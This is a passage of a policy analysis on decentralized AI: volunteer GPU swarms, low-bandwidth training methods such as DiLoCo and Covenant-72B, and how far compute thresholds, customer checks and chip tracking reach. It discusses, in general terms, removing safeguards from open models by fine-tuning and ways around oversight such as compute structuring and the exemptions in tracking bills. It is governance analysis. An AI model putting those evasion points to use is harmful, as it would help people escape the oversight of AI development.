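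Removing safeguards is a more modest goal than building an assistant. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate it measured among open models. That rate applies to the model as released. Models learn to refuse during training, and anyone who has the weights can train them further. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), which covers work by the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that people can remove the guardrails from open models. The institute found that the best of these models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. A high refusal rate is therefore good evidence about a hosted model, but weak evidence about what a determined user can do with a downloaded copy.

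Pooling consumer GPUs does little to change who can modify a model, because one person with rented GPUs can do it and publish the result for everyone else to download. A swarm matters more afterward, as a place to run the modified model where no host can refuse it.

Reinforcement learning may suit scattered machines better than other kinds of adaptation, because most of the GPU time goes to generating the model's attempts at a task, which each machine can do alone. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that the machines can keep working with a version of the model two to five updates old while they wait for new weights. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 nodes generated attempts, using four times as much computation as the nodes that updated the weights.

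INTELLECT-2's results were less impressive than the logistics of training it. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they say the cause may be a wider problem with this type of training. Prime Intellect then trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting. Clark's expectation that adaptation would spread still looks sound, but more because people can fine-tune models cheaply on a few rented GPUs than because volunteers pool their own.

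### Training from scratch

When several machines train one model in the usual way, each holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the text and computes a change to every parameter. The machines average these changes after every step. Each set of changes is as large as the model itself, which is far too much to send over a home connection at every step. Epoch AI calculates that at a typical upload speed of 60 Mbit/s, sharing a single update to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek v3 would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

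Researchers have cut this traffic by having machines share less often and send less each time. In DiLoCo, a 2023 method, each machine trains alone for up to 500 steps and then shares only the total change, with a small loss of quality. The machines can also round the numbers in each message to fewer bits and send only the largest ones. Each machine records what it leaves out and adds it to the next message, so small changes are eventually shared.

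Covenant-72B combined these ideas. In each round, machine *r* starts with the shared model *θ*, trains alone for 30 steps to produce *θᵣ*, and sends a compressed version of the change, *Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ*. All the machines then subtract the average of the compressed changes, multiplied by a step size *α*, from *θ*. For most of the model's tables, compression keeps only the 64 largest values in each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each block then takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Since the machines share only once every 30 steps, total traffic falls more than 4,000-fold.

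Lidin reports that in each round of Covenant-72B's training, the GPUs computed for 20 minutes and then communicated for 70 seconds, so they were computing about 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, was 82%. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 (70B), though it did worse on some other tests. Llama 2 came out in 2023 and was trained on almost twice as much text.

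This weakens Erdil's argument that the internet is too slow, at least for well-equipped participants. Memory is now a bigger obstacle for gaming cards. Each Covenant-72B participant had to hold a complete copy of the model and the optimizer's records, which take up more than 1.1 TB at 16 bytes per parameter, so the team expected everyone to bring at least eight B200s. The alternative is to split the model across machines, as Petals does. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way through a volunteer network, by shrinking the data that passes between layers as much as 100-fold. That model is about a tenth the size of Covenant-72B.

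Covenant-72B also relied on central services, although its membership was open. Participants exchanged their updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, a large American internet company. A validator tested whether each update improved the model and chose at most 20 contributors per round. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, and about 17 contributed in a typical round. An authority that wanted to disrupt a run like this could have contacted Cloudflare, though the organizers could presumably have moved to another company.

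The larger gap is in total computation. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about one-thousandth of the computation used to train frontier models such as Grok 4. Decentralized runs were growing about 20-fold a year, however, and frontier runs about 5-fold. Epoch AI calculates that the gap would close in five and a half years if both rates continued. It doesn't expect this to happen this decade, because decentralized projects would struggle to gather enough chips.

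Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion training tokens, took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is near the top of the range Epoch AI had already given for decentralized runs. A full round used around 160 data-center GPUs, while Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 for about two months, according to Franzen.

Epoch AI uses Folding@home to estimate how much compute volunteers could supply. At its peak, the project reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, about twice Long's figure. Running at that rate for 100 days would yield about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4.

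That comparison overstates what volunteers could supply because it treats a brief peak as steady. Kryś and colleagues also warn against translating the raw figure directly to AI, because the computation is very different. Protein simulation divides into jobs that computers can do separately, whereas machines training a model have to keep combining their work. Epoch AI assumes that, even in data centers, training gets about 30% of a chip's theoretical speed. DiLoCo also becomes less efficient as machines join. Going from one machine to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation, and Epoch AI's simple extrapolation to 10,000 machines leaves only a sixth of it. Applying both adjustments to the Folding@home figure leaves about 10²⁴ FLOP, only twice what Covenant-72B used.

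Long's comparison with Bitcoin suggests that networks could grow larger if they paid their members. Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that the same sum spent on AI chips would support a frontier-scale run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Enough chips exist, since even the largest data centers hold less than 2% of the world's AI computing power, but someone would have to persuade their owners to lend them. The companies that own the most chips can train more efficiently in their own data centers, so the evidence on this point favors Heim and Pilz.

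It also suggests that decentralized pretraining adds little to the spread of AI while companies keep giving away better models. People who want a capable model can download Large 4 and have no reason to spend months training a rival to Llama 2. That would change if the companies stopped publishing weights. Epoch AI also points out that rules based on finding large data centers can't cover models small enough for decentralized projects to train, and these projects can train increasingly large models.

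## What chip tracking, compute thresholds and customer checks can still reach

Most AI laws require developers to report on themselves, so they don't depend on anyone finding a data center. Self-reporting works reasonably well for a company such as Mistral, which has an address, investors and lawyers. The owners of 27 gaming cards have less to lose, and in most cases current law doesn't require them to report anything.

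### Compute thresholds

Three compute thresholds are in force or about to be:

- The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari explains that the Act treats general-purpose models above it as posing systemic risk, so their developers must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.
- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies above 10²⁶ FLOP.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10²⁶.

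In both states, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework.

Running a finished model adds nothing to these totals. A swarm could serve Large 4 for years without getting any closer to a threshold.

Fine-tuning does count as training, but the amounts are tiny. At six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes:

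6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is about two million times below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than 20 million times below the American ones. To reach the EU threshold, a group would have to fine-tune the model on about 24 trillion tokens, more text than Meta used to train Llama 3 from scratch.

California's law counts fine-tuning toward its computation threshold, but people become frontier developers only if they use more than that amount themselves. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third is about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 500,000 times the example above. Even the fine-tuning that turned Covenant-72B into a chat model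 used far less than a third of that model's original training computation.

A lower threshold wouldn't help much. One low enough to cover a 10-million-token run would also cover students, hobbyists and small companies, most of whose projects are harmless. The amount of computation is also a poor guide to danger at this scale, since a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

Thresholds can still cover the companies that train the models that swarms run. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 GPUs for two months. At 30% of their theoretical speed, those GPUs would have performed roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if they were H100s, and more than twice as much if they were newer B200s. Large 4 is therefore probably near the EU threshold, either above or below it, and well below the American ones.

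Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute set as the EU's threshold. If decentralized runs kept growing 20-fold a year, one would cross the threshold in 2027. The participants would then have to decide who was responsible for reporting the run, and regulators would have trouble checking how much compute it had used. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves.

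### Customer checks

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies investigate their largest AI customers. Providers can easily convert the hours on a customer's bill into FLOP. For example, 1,000 H100s running for 30 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations at 16-bit precision.

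The checks would start at roughly the amount of computing power used to train GPT-4, with warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of that amount. Above that level, the provider would verify the company, its directors and its ultimate owners, and ask what the computing power was for. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile, and the government could order it to cut them off. The provider wouldn't need to look at customers' code or data. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use far less than the threshold or far more.

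A swarm of home GPUs has no cloud provider, so nobody would run these checks. Renting the same hardware wouldn't trigger them either, because 20 rented RTX 5090 cards running Large 4 would take about 75 years at top speed to use as much computation as GPT-4's training. Egan and Heim also excluded running models from their proposal, though they suggested that oversight of it might come later.

They did raise the possibility of light identity checks for all cloud customers, with the full investigation only for the largest. These checks would be more useful against small-scale misuse. They wouldn't prevent it by themselves, but investigators could find out afterward who rented the GPUs. They would also cover anyone trying to serve a modified model to thousands of users, because that usually takes rented data-center hardware.

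A 2021 executive order from President Trump told the US Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identities of foreign customers, as a defense against hacking. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added reporting duties for developers and for owners of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would require cloud providers to carry out the identity checks and report large training runs by foreign customers. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

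The closest thing to a customer check now in force is a rule the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced on 19 November 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls had not previously stopped data centers from offering remote access. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that nobody could legally ship to it without a license.

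The new rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. Linked data centers count together, so a provider can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites.

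Suppliers and data centers will have to learn who their large customers are and where those customers' parent companies are based. But the rule is about nationality and scale, so complying with it doesn't reveal what a customer is doing with the chips. It also doesn't cover a person in China who uses a swarm of gaming cards in European homes. That person gains little from the gap, since the swarm is slow and the weights are already public.

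All customer checks are vulnerable to compute structuring, which means splitting AI work among several cloud providers so that none of them sees enough to trigger a report. Egan and Heim recognized this weakness from banking, where people broke up transactions to avoid a $10,000 reporting limit. Transformer reports that Heim and Pilz's solution is a government program through which providers share information about their customers.

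US antitrust law may restrict that kind of sharing between competitors, so Egan and Heim recommend official guidance or legal protection for it. They also point to private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. Kryś and colleagues think progress on these checks is too slow. They are unsure how often anyone will try to split a training run, but methods that need less communication make it much easier.

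### Chip tracking

Export controls, the oldest form of chip oversight, apply to some gaming cards. In October 2023 the US extended its restrictions on sales to China to cover the fastest cards, including the RTX 4090. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips.

Newer proposals concentrate on data centers. In June 2026, Representative Mast of Florida proposed requiring a license to export chips rated at 4,800 TPP or more to China and several other countries (Mast 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). An RTX 5090 is rated at about 6,700 by Nvidia's figures, but the amendment exempts products that aren't designed or marketed for data centers. Export controls wouldn't reveal much about a swarm in any case, because they don't track how a card is used after it is sold,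 and one bought legally in Ohio or Berlin can join a swarm the same day.

The Chip Security Act would track exported chips after they are sold. A committee voted 42 to 0 in favor of it (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Huizenga, a Michigan congressman, offered a version for the annual defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). His version would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. It would also require a way to detect illegally diverted chips, which could be an inspection, a statement from a trusted company, or a location check.

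In one kind of location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which gives a maximum distance between them. Signals travel through optical fiber at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away.

Huizenga's text exempts every chip inside the United States and any chip that isn't designed or marketed for AI data centers. Almost any volunteer's card would qualify for at least one exemption. Even without the exemptions, a location check would show only whether a card was where it was supposed to be, not what it was doing.

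There is also a dispute over whether the checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster, who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia never put this in writing.

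*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) makes the simpler objection that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, and a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and the department could fix the problem by inspecting without notice.

Congress had not passed the bill by 4 December 2026. The day before, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip bills to the defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as the last approval the bills needed to be included. The final text could still differ from Huizenga's.

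A meter built into the chip would do more than a location check because it could count operations, which would help regulators verify a developer's reported total. H100s already have performance counters, but Ansari considers them weak against a determined owner because they were made for debugging. A secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, and it would not cover gaming cards already in people's homes.

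*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further than any current bill. Its draft treaty, led by the US and China, would require any group of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s to be in a registered and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have 1,280 GB of memory. A training run on them would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring would begin, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban would apply.

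One 24 GB gaming card has less than 2% of the memory allowed. Exceeding the limit would take 54 of them, twice as many as a swarm needs for a 4-bit copy of Large 4. Chips networked to work on the same task count together, so a swarm of 54 cards would break the rule even if each card were in a different home.

That swarm could be hard to find, however. Scher and colleagues concede that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to locate. They ask governments only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. An RTX 5090 is about 0.4 H100-equivalents, so buying a single card wouldn't attract attention.

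Decentralized training would be much easier to catch. Each Covenant-72B participant was expected to have eight B200s, which exceed the limit on both speed and memory, so every participant would have had to register even if nobody had noticed the network connecting them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. Rahman concludes that under today's weaker rules, a well-funded developer could exceed existing thresholds on dispersed hardware at extra cost, and that chip registries, whistleblower programs and inspections would help restore enforcement.

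The table below summarizes what each tool can reach.

| Tool | Running a released model | Adapting a released model | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Nothing | Only very large modifications | Frontier developers, but no decentralized run so far |
| Customer checks | Rented hardware, if checks cover small customers | Rented hardware, if checks cover small customers | Large rentals, if providers share information |
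| Chip tracking | Data-center chips, but not what they are doing | Data-center chips, but not what they are doing | Large holdings of chips, including those of major participants in decentralized runs |

### Once the weights are public

Volunteers can run a model only after its developer has made the most important decision, to publish the weights. US export rules have never controlled that decision. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) restricted exports of weights only for certain advanced closed models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using open models, and would only ban modifying them with more than 10²³ FLOP, about 24,000 times the compute in the fine-tuning example above.

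The main reason to restrict the release of a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. A company that hosts its own model can refuse requests, watch for misuse, fix a safeguard that fails and close accounts. It loses all these options once it publishes the weights.

The main argument against restriction is that it often achieves little. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people can already do by other means. By the same test, withholding a model mostly inconveniences honest users if a similar one is already public. An American restriction also wouldn't bind developers in China or France. And some users have good reasons to want a model that no company can withdraw or monitor.

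Restriction therefore makes most sense for a model that would be the first open one with a particular dangerous ability, and is hard to justify for one that only matches what people can already download. It can also be temporary, since delaying a release gives defenders more time to find and fix security flaws.

Developers can also make a model safer before they release it. Teaching it to refuse is a weak protection because users can train the refusals away. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is stronger, since the user then has to supply the missing knowledge. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered out text related to biological weapons. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, but could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Filtering is harder to apply to hacking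 because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as securing it.

The remaining protection is to make misuse less damaging, and Kryś and colleagues want more research on this resilience. Software companies can fix flaws faster, and firms that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders for dangerous sequences. These measures work whether an attacker uses a swarm, a desktop computer or a commercial service. But they take years to put in place, while an open model is available everywhere on the day it is released.
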